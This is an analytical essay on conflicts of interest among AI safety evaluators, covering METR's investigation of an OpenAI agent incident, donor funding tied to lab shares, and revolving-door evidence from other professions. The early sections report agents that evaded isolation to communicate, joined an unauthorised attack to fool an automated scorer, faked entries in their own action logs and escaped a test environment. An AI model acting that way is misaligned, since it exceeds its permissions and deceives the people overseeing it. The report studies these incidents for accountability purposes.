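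They tested how complete the records were by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This test would have revealed if OpenAI had held back many of the important transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, so the test would have missed the gap if the company had also removed the matching messages.

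The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had built the datasets. A former OpenAI engineer might have known some of the answers and asked for the larger set of transcripts on the first day.

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published an account of what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI provided the interviews and most of the transcripts. But the investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

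#### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the published report.

OpenAI used its power over what the investigators could publish mainly to protect intellectual property. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

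The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gave them some leverage, because OpenAI couldn't hide an important finding without readers learning that something was missing.

OpenAI commented on more than secrets, and after receiving its comments the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Authors often let the subject of a report comment on a draft, and this can remove real mistakes. But emphasis and tone affect how serious a finding sounds, and outsiders can't compare the draft with the final report.

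#### The conflicts they disclosed

METR took no payment for the work but disclosed that the investigators had used about $400,000 of free API credits. It could have paid for them, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. But OpenAI also made two exceptions that METR might not have been able to buy. It raised the investigators' rate limit for its model tenfold and switched off safety filters that had blocked some of their analysis.

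In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues described a less obvious conflict. METR relies on good relationships with companies, and the researchers knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

This frank admission is more informative than a general assurance of independence, but readers still can't see which passages the investigators changed or how much. The disclosures at the front of the report cover METR's dealings with OpenAI but not the investigators' personal finances.

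#### What they found

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the faked entries that the investigators found were small experiments, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents had used them to deceive people.

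Most of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. But about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, although OpenAI had turned off the model's hacking filters for the test. OpenAI therefore couldn't attribute the whole episode to an experimental model.

These findings were embarrassing, and the press treated them that way. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee that their agents wouldn't escape a testing environment. One of the investigators publicly called the incident a major warning shot, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate in September. METR spoke publicly about the incident despite its tie to OpenAI through its founder and its reliance on the company's help.

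#### What they couldn't check

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had described both in a public talk, so it wasn't hiding them, but the investigators couldn't test its account.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Most were about the agents, such as what they did, why, and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to their behaviour. This was a fair question, even if it could look like an attempt to shift the blame. The test's authors estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to cheat.

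The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Answering them would have required the investigators to judge people at OpenAI, including managers. An investigator with no ties to OpenAI would have faced the same limits under the same terms.

The investigators also had to rely on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis, because most transcripts were too long for three people to study in six days. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. A model from another company would have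 avoided this particular problem, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, with full control over what they publish. If labs wouldn't agree to this, the commenter thought the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

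That criticism is largely right. The investigators' own account suggests that their concern for future access affected the wording, but OpenAI's limits on the questions probably affected the result more. Choosing people with fewer ties might have produced a sharper report on the agents, but it wouldn't have produced one on OpenAI's safeguards.

### Former staff as critics

Some of the harshest criticism of AI labs comes from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson all attacked OpenAI after leaving. Brundage is more moderate, but he told Kahn that the labs "kind of write their own rules". These examples suggest that working at a lab does not reliably make people loyal to it.

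People who leave a lab without complaints rarely make the news, so the former staff who speak publicly may not represent the rest. Suppose 500 people have left a lab, 20 of them discuss it in public, and 18 of those are critical. The 480 who have said nothing might all be content, or 100 of them might have serious complaints but keep quiet to protect their shares, their friendships or their chances of returning. In either case, the public would hear the same 18 critics, and former staff would seem to be tough judges.

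Some of the best-known critics, including Kokotajlo and Coxon, had been willing to leave a lab without its equity. This is consistent with ties discouraging criticism, but it could also be that people with strong convictions are more willing to give up money and would have spoken out anyway. Coxon criticised OpenAI while he still owned its shares, so a financial tie doesn't silence everyone.

Kokotajlo's willingness to denounce OpenAI is also weak evidence about whether Owen would grade his old lab's tests fairly, because critics and assessors do different jobs. A critic can choose the facts that support her warning, while an assessor must also report results that favour the lab.

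Assessments have their own selection problem, because labs usually choose who gets access to do them. A lab could pass over its harshest critics among former employees and invite people it expects to be reasonable. If it did so consistently, the published assessments would be milder overall than the opinions of everyone qualified to write them, even if every assessor was honest.

OpenAI gave METR access again after the August report. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found a number of new weaknesses. METR published the results in October. By then OpenAI had also dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the August investigation, for reasons that the two sides dispute. The October work is good evidence that METR didn't lose its access over one critical report. But politicians and journalists were watching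 OpenAI closely that autumn, so shutting METR out then would have been awkward.

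## Who pays for the safety organisations that former staff join?

METR and AVERI take no cash from AI companies, so they depend on donors to pay the former lab staff who work for them. Some of the people most eager to fund AI safety got rich from shares in the labs that these organisations assess. Even if an evaluator made all its employees sell their lab shares, much of its budget could still come from people who own such shares.

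### From a lab share to a grant

People who give away shares often use a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity holds for a donor. The donor gives the charity her shares, usually gets a tax deduction straight away, and later recommends which organisations should receive the money. The charity has the final say but normally follows her advice.

Suppose Tessa's old lab has gone public and she gives 500 of her 2,000 shares, worth $200,000, to such a fund. The charity sells them, and a year later she recommends a $50,000 grant to the evaluator where Owen works. A fall in the lab's share price can't reduce that grant, because the fund holds cash, but it could reduce Tessa's next gift, because she still owns 1,500 shares.

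Tessa can ask the charity not to tell Owen's employer who she is. The evaluator then can't try to please her, but it also can't check whether she works at a lab it tests, which makes a ban on gifts from lab employees hard to enforce. The money may also arrive late, since donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

OpenAI has given its staff few chances to donate their equity. It held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, and in November 2025 it let current and former employees donate vested equity again, about 18 months later than planned (Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025)). In 2024, OpenAI had said that future rounds would probably exclude former staff.

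Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff, and about half the workforce takes part. If a longer-serving employee pledges $200,000 of stock, Anthropic adds $600,000, for a total of $800,000.

The match makes it harder to tell an employee's gift from a company's. AVERI accepts money from employees but not from companies, so it would have to decide whether matched shares count as the employee's gift or the company's. METR avoids the problem by accepting money from neither.

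### What Anthropic's listing could add

TechCrunch made the best available estimate on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. It valued the company's charitable commitments at about $156 billion, based on a price of roughly $95 a share. Canelakes repeated the calculation using the closing price four days later and got $144 billion. At the next day's close of $81.91, the commitments would have been worth about $135 billion.

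TechCrunch left out the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The table uses that price for each part.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable for grants |
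| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Lock-up, then no deadline for paying out |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | The amount depends on what employees pledge |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Founders can withdraw it; lock-up of up to a year |

Together these come to about $248 billion, or roughly 18% of the company. Anthropic has given a figure of about 20%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. A small gap isn't surprising, because the amount employees have pledged is TechCrunch's estimate.

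The founders' pledges are the largest part of this funding and the least certain. In its listing documents, Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder who keeps only 2% of the shares he held at the listing still helps decide how the founders' joint 50.1% of the general shareholder vote is cast. (A separate trust can appoint most of the board.) If such a founder gave an evaluator a grant, he would no longer have much to gain from Anthropic's share price but would still help to control the company.

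Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so the fund's grants are company money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and suggests large donations to non-profits or payments to particular groups of people as possible uses. Unlike a private foundation, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express (*From Carnegie to Claude*) that decisions stay with the company and that "transparency is voluntary".

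Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that donors connected with the AI industry gave about $40 million to farm animal causes in the first seven months of 2026. Other donors will prefer malaria nets or political campaigns. But AI safety is a small field, and even 1% of the $20 billion that employees have pledged would give it $200 million, before any match.

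### Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the main funders of AI safety. It grew out of the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and also supports global health and animal welfare. It helped start Redwood Research, which later took part in the investigation of OpenAI's agents. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood a $36 million grant in November 2025.

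In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) used that grant to argue that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A financial derivative's value depends on the price of something else, so on this view the budgets of the labs' critics will rise and fall with the labs' share prices.

Redwood would keep the $36 million it already has from Coefficient even if Anthropic's shares fell. Coefficient made the grant a year before Anthropic listed, and most of the money Coefficient has given away came from a Facebook fortune.

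Stan's argument is stronger for future grants. Coefficient now raises money from many donors and invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. This suits newly rich lab employees who have little time to choose charities. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that donors other than her and Moskovitz provided over $200 million in 2025. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives.

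But the $40 billion in Smith's headline is a projection of how much AI wealth could add to all American philanthropy each year. It assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both list, which OpenAI hasn't yet done, and that the new donors spend 10% of their charitable assets each year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much of the money his organisation would handle. Lab shares may well pay for much of the growth in safety work, but there is no evidence that Redwood would close without them.

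### Coefficient's links to Anthropic

"We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. He said he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't control Coefficient, but the two have had close financial and family ties.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. But they didn't name the non-profit. If it still holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well, and outsiders can't tell whether any of that money will go to people who assess Anthropic.

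Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has said publicly that the marriage gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient also has a tie to OpenAI through Jacob Trefethen, who left Coefficient to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on preventing and treating disease.

Coefficient has been fairly open about its influence. In October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, it conceded in a post that it held "a concentrated share" of charitable funding for AI safety, and it asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes this, along with an accusation that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so at least one grantee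 has felt able to publish criticism of it.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a funder of tests

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, plans to pay for independent testing of AI models. Its stake of about 26% in the company was worth around $130 billion after the October 2025 restructuring. If its share hasn't changed, the stake would be worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's later valuation of $852 billion.

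OpenAI's non-profit foundation gave away $7.5 million in 2024, and its largest grant was $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г*. The foundation now expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas including medicine, jobs and the risks of AI.

The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes the testing programme, which will fund independent evaluations, stronger industry standards and basic safety research. The new officer will investigate possible grants and recommend them to the board, and may help to found new organisations. The foundation also intends to give grantees "AI resources", which could leave them dependent on it for more than money.

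The board that approves these grants also has power over OpenAI. In November 2025, Sam Altman sat on the board while running the company. Suppose the foundation pays an evaluator $5 million, and the evaluator finds a flaw in an OpenAI model that lowers the company's value by 1%. The foundation's stake would fall by about $2.2 billion, more than twice the minimum it plans to spend in a year on all its work. The foundation might still welcome the finding, because its purpose is to make AI benefit humanity and because a flaw discovered after release could cost it far more. But the evaluator can't be sure how the board will view the finding when the grant comes up for renewal.

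A harsh report on Anthropic's models might help OpenAI, so an evaluator that wanted to please its funder could also be tougher on rivals without ever going easy on OpenAI. The advertisement doesn't cover how the foundation would handle a grantee that tests OpenAI's own models.

Bella DeVaan, who studies philanthropy by the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, told AP, "The fox can't guard the henhouse." She was objecting to AI companies deciding for themselves what they owe the public, but her objection applies at least as well to the foundation's testing grants. The foundation could weaken it by letting people with no stake in OpenAI choose the recipients.

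### How a grantee depends on shares it doesn't own

Suppose the evaluator that employs Owen spends $10 million a year, of which $4 million comes from people whose wealth is mostly shares in one lab. These donors give away a fixed fraction of their wealth each year. If the lab's shares fall by a quarter, the evaluator loses about $1 million, a tenth of its budget, and may have to lay off staff, even though neither it nor Owen owns any shares in the lab.

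His own report would matter much less. If it took 1% off the share price, donations would fall by $40,000. A bigger danger is that it offends a donor. If one donor gives $2 million of the $4 million, and there is a 10% chance that a harsh report would make her stop, the expected loss is $200,000. As with Tessa's shares, offending one person could lose more money than a fall in the share price.

Recusal doesn't solve this. An evaluator can take Owen off an audit because of his shares and give the job to a colleague who owns none, but the colleague's salary comes out of the same budget.

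When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities in this field that had counted on grants from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost money they had expected, and some also lost money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic stock in the same way. He is probably right, but future gifts could still stop.

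Donors can also affect which groups get started. Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". If most lab employees agree with him, they will more readily fund groups that test models than groups that want labs to stop building them. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, one of the groups that want a halt. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic. A funder can turn down an applicant for many reasons, so the refusal is weak evidence of that motive. But even if every published test is honest, the field as a whole could neglect questions its donors dislike.

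Karnofsky led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic stock could meet this recommendation, as most people would read it, even if its donors' wealth rose and fell with Anthropic's shares.

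The non-profits differ in how they handle donations from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer in early 2026 that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It said it usually applied tighter limits in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Its current policy is stricter and bans gifts from lab employees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

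### The case for taking the money

Some donors want evaluators to be critical. A lab employee who worries about her employer's safety work may give to an evaluator because she can't fix the problem from inside. Once she has given her shares away, she also has less to lose from a bad report. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism (a movement to do the most good per dollar, to which many of these donors belong), told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff spending money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. An evaluator can't easily tell in advance which donors will keep supporting it after a damaging report.

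Having many donors also helps. If 40 people each gave Owen's employer $100,000, losing one would cost it 1% of its budget, so no single donor could threaten it. Effective altruists learned from FTX not to rely too heavily on one funder, according to Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity funds research on wild animals.

Having 40 donors protects the evaluator if one of them gets angry, but not if the share price falls, which would affect all 40 at once. The protection is also weaker if the donors all follow the same adviser, because the evaluator would then depend on that adviser's approval. This could happen if busy employees leave their choices to Coefficient or to a similar service such as Longview Philanthropy.

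Refusing the money may also mean nobody does the work. Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He also thought companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Berger runs a funder, so he has an interest in saying funders are needed, but it is hard to name another source that would have paid for Redwood's early work.

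METR has turned down donations and still raised large sums, so refusal is possible. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and donors with no connection to a lab are more likely to have heard of it than of a new group. A small evaluator that copied METR's policy might never grow large enough to test anything. A small evaluator could reasonably accept lab employees' money at first, cap each person's donations, and replace them as it finds other donors.

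### Joe Carlsmith's move from a funder to Anthropic

People also move from the funders to the labs. Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 and led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. Ajeya Cotra, who later investigated OpenAI's agents for METR, wrote some of the research he credits to that project. In November 2025 Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude and the written principles that guide the model's behaviour.

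Carlsmith explained his decision in detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought he might do more there than anywhere else. He was more worried than most of its staff seemed to be about AI systems pursuing their own goals, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation.

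Carlsmith took several of the objections seriously. One was that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make outsiders less willing to criticise the company. He called this a real concern and admitted that he was adding to it.

Another concern was that he would no longer be able to speak freely. Before he started, he and Anthropic agreed that it would approve what he published about his work there. He could write what he liked on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and he would keep the company's communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI. He still expected some social pressure, and said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted.

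Anthropic's equity was another concern. Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He already had a milder form of this interest while working for a funder, because he owned shares in listed companies that tend to rise with AI. He could have reduced the risk further by declining the equity, though this would probably have cost him a great deal of money.

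Moves like his create ties for the colleagues who stay. A grant-maker at Coefficient who decides whether to fund a group that tests Anthropic's models may now have a friend at the company whose work that group will criticise. If she hopes to follow him, she has the same reason as Owen to stay on good terms with the lab. If Carlsmith returned to grant-making, he could still hold vested Anthropic shares while helping to choose which of the company's evaluators get funding.

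## What do auditing, medicine and finance show about such ties?

Other professions have had these ties much longer than AI has, and researchers have measured some of their effects. People who hoped to join a company they were judging sometimes did it favours, but the prospect of a job also made some of them work harder. Accountants who oversee their old firm are slow to dismiss it, yet the audits they supervise seem to be better than average.

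### Overseeing a former employer

The directors on a listed company's audit committee hire, supervise and sometimes dismiss the outside firm that checks the company's accounts. Some of these directors used to be partners in that firm. Their position is the closest match to that of a former AI researcher who assesses her old lab.

*Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* (Christensen, Omer and colleagues, 2019) studied clients of the four largest accounting firms between 2004 and 2012. Its data covered 22,840 company-years (a company-year is one company observed for one year) and 4,906 companies, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*. In about 6% of the company-years, a former partner of the company's own auditor sat on its audit committee.

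These committees were 35% less likely to dismiss the auditor in the following year, which works out to about two dismissals a year for every 100 companies instead of three. Christensen and colleagues explain the result with social identity theory, which holds that people come to see an organisation as part of who they are and may still do so after they leave. They cite an earlier survey in which former partners were inclined to help their old firm, though not necessarily on purpose.

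Companies with a former partner of their auditor on the committee were 21% less likely to publish accounts that they later had to correct (roughly 13 sets of accounts in 100 instead of 16). These companies also paid about 3% less for the audit, so the former partners don't seem to have steered extra money to their old firm. Former partners of other large accounting firms made no clear difference to accuracy, which suggests that it helped to know the company's own auditor and not just auditing in general.

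Companies chose their own committee members, though, and those that picked a former partner may have differed in other ways. The researchers weighted their comparison group to match on size, profit and many other characteristics, but they couldn't match on traits they hadn't measured, such as how much the directors cared about honest accounts. Corrections are also an imperfect measure of quality, because companies only correct errors that someone finds. A committee that keeps the same auditor longer gives fewer new auditors the chance to find old mistakes.

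The study has a disclosed conflict of interest. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, funded the project, and one author received money from the Deloitte Foundation. Accounting firms would probably welcome the paper's conclusion that cooling-off rules could keep qualified people off audit committees. That doesn't make it wrong, but it would be good to see the same result from researchers without industry funding.

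In *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) studied companies that employed a former partner of their auditor as an officer or director, so the auditors were judging a former colleague.

Menon and Williams measured accruals, the part of a company's profit that it hasn't yet received or paid in cash. Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million but took in only $7 million in cash. The other $3 million is accruals. If a statistical model predicts $2 million of accruals for a company in its position, the remaining $1 million is "abnormal" and may be a sign that managers have made the accounts look better than they should. In data for 1998 and 1999, companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals than others, even when compared with companies that had performed similarly. Unexpectedly many of them also just met stock analysts' profit forecasts,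 and few just missed.

Estimates of abnormal accruals depend on the model used, and an unusual accrual can be honest. Even if the accruals were dishonest, the auditors may not have been lenient, because a former partner might know how far a company can stretch the rules before an auditor objects.

Later evidence points the other way. Christensen and colleagues found that companies whose chief executive or finance chief had been a partner at the auditor had less than half the usual odds of a misstatement. Their data begin after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American auditing rules, and they think the stricter rules made the old problem less common. This is plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. Some studies of finance chiefs hired straight from the auditor found no link with accruals.

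A similar tie has existed in AI. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research and later worked at OpenAI. Any Apollo staff who tested OpenAI's models while he was there might have been judging their co-founder's work. If the auditing evidence applies to AI, the rules for such tests could matter as much as the personal tie.

### Judging a future employer

Someone who wants a job at a company he is judging can try to please it by being lenient, or impress it by doing his work well. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, call these the "rent seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses. There is evidence for both, sometimes from the same group of people.

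#### Credit analysts

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings with those from other agencies to estimate what rating an analyst with no job in prospect would have given. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved.

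The analysts didn't appear to inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered, so they weren't just generous to everyone. Market prices suggested that their inflated ratings had become less informative, so they hadn't spotted strengths that everyone else had missed either. But the study covers analysts who moved, and it can't show how an analyst behaves when he only hopes for a job offer.

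Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found more favourable evidence about the same kind of move. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who together issued 24,406 ratings of securitised products (investments built from bundles of loans) from 2000 to 2009. Later, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated personally. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by how much Moody's later changed their ratings. A separate team made those changes, so the analysts couldn't protect their own records.

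Banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average, usually better than about five in six colleagues, was 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. To test whether the chance of a job had made analysts more careful or banks had just picked people who were already careful, Kempf tracked the same analysts as their job prospects rose and fell, for example when banks were hiring more people. When the chance of a job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

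But Kempf also found signs of favours. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, although being optimistic about everything was not linked to getting a bank job. She therefore thinks barring analysts from joining companies they have recently rated would do less damage than barring them from all banks.

Her comparisons were all between colleagues at one agency, which limits what they can show. If every analyst at Moody's had rated the same product too generously, the most accurate of them could still have been badly wrong. The same could happen among AI evaluators who share a mistaken assumption.

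#### Patent examiners

A patent examiner decides whether an inventor deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Law firms file many of the applications, and some examiners later join those firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than 10,000 US examiners and over a million applications. About 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, according to a law firm's blog post, Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*.

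Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effects were strongest in years when firms were recruiting (*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*). This timing is hard to explain if the examiners simply thought certain firms wrote better applications.

The patents were also broader and seemed worse, since later patents cited them less often. An application lists claims, each describing something that nobody else may copy, and examiners often make applicants drop some. In one of Tabakovic and Wollmann's tests, examiners removed 1.42 fewer claims from applications by a firm they later joined. The researchers say some of their estimates of breadth shrink when they limit the influence of extreme cases. Citations are also a rough guide to quality, because other inventors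 may ignore a good patent in an unfashionable field.

#### SEC lawyers

The best-known evidence for the human capital hypothesis comes from deHaan and colleagues, who examined the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers involved in civil suits between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive than their colleagues in referring cases to the Justice Department and in naming chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covered an early draft of the study.

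The study only includes suits that were filed, so it would miss a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation to please a future employer. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg, who had investigated the SEC's revolving door for a watchdog group, didn't dispute the findings but said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before a suit was filed. Tough enforcement also isn't necessarily accurate, since a lawyer could show off by pursuing an executive who had done nothing wrong.

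*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) makes a similar point about government in general, saying that whether the revolving door is good or bad can vary by agency.

These results might differ because the future employers want different things. A patent firm gains directly when an examiner grants its client a patent. A law firm that defends executives needs people who know how to fight a case, and a lawyer can prove that skill by fighting a case against the firm's clients. An AI lab might want either leniency or skill from Owen, the auditor from earlier, and which he tries to offer may depend on whether he would report to the head of safety or the head of sales.

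### Taking money from the company being judged

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. A 2017 Cochrane review (a systematic summary of the available medical evidence) by Lundh and colleagues pooled research on whether this affects the results. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a drug or device worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37), according to *Standardization of laparoscopic intraperitoneal onlay mesh repair for incisional hernia*, a surgical paper that cites the review. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

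That figure comes from 25 of the 75 papers in the review, and the reviewers rated the evidence moderate quality. An earlier version of the review, of 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that a treatment was beneficial (*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*). The result on harms is particularly relevant to AI evaluators, whose job is mostly to find harms.

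More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funding. They favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with at least one industry-affiliated author, compared with 79% of the rest. Outsiders could get the data from only five of the 409 trials.

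None of this proves that money changed anyone's judgement. A company may pay the whole cost of a trial only when it is confident in the drug. Other researchers may also be more likely to cite a trial if the drug worked, which would push up every percentage in that sample. Lundh's comparison has a version of the first problem, because companies don't choose at random which drugs to test.

A sponsor can also get a favourable result without influencing the scientists. It can compare its drug with a weak rival, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The published evidence would then make the drug look better than it is, even if every researcher involved were scrupulous.

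AI labs have similar opportunities. For example, OpenAI kept its safeguards out of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who refuse a lab's money can still face this problem, because the lab's control comes from owning the model.

The comparison with drug trials is weaker for lab-funded safety research that doesn't test a product, such as most of the work by Anthropic's fellows. That research is more like basic science, and less is known about how industry money affects basic science.

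### Does disclosure help?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest requires people to disclose them. Disclosure is easy and doesn't force anyone to give up money or work. It is supposed to make the adviser more careful and the listener more sceptical.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can harm the people it is meant to protect. In their experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was too high. The experimenters told only some of the guessers about this conflict.

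Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their advice even more when the guesser knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser may raise his figure because he expects the guesser to discount it. He may also feel morally free to exaggerate because the guesser has been warned. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough.

Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser who hasn't disclosed his conflict of interest says it holds $23, and one who has disclosed his says $27. A listener who takes $2 off the second estimate to allow for the conflict arrives at $25, which is further from the truth than the $23 she would have accepted if she had fully believed the first adviser.

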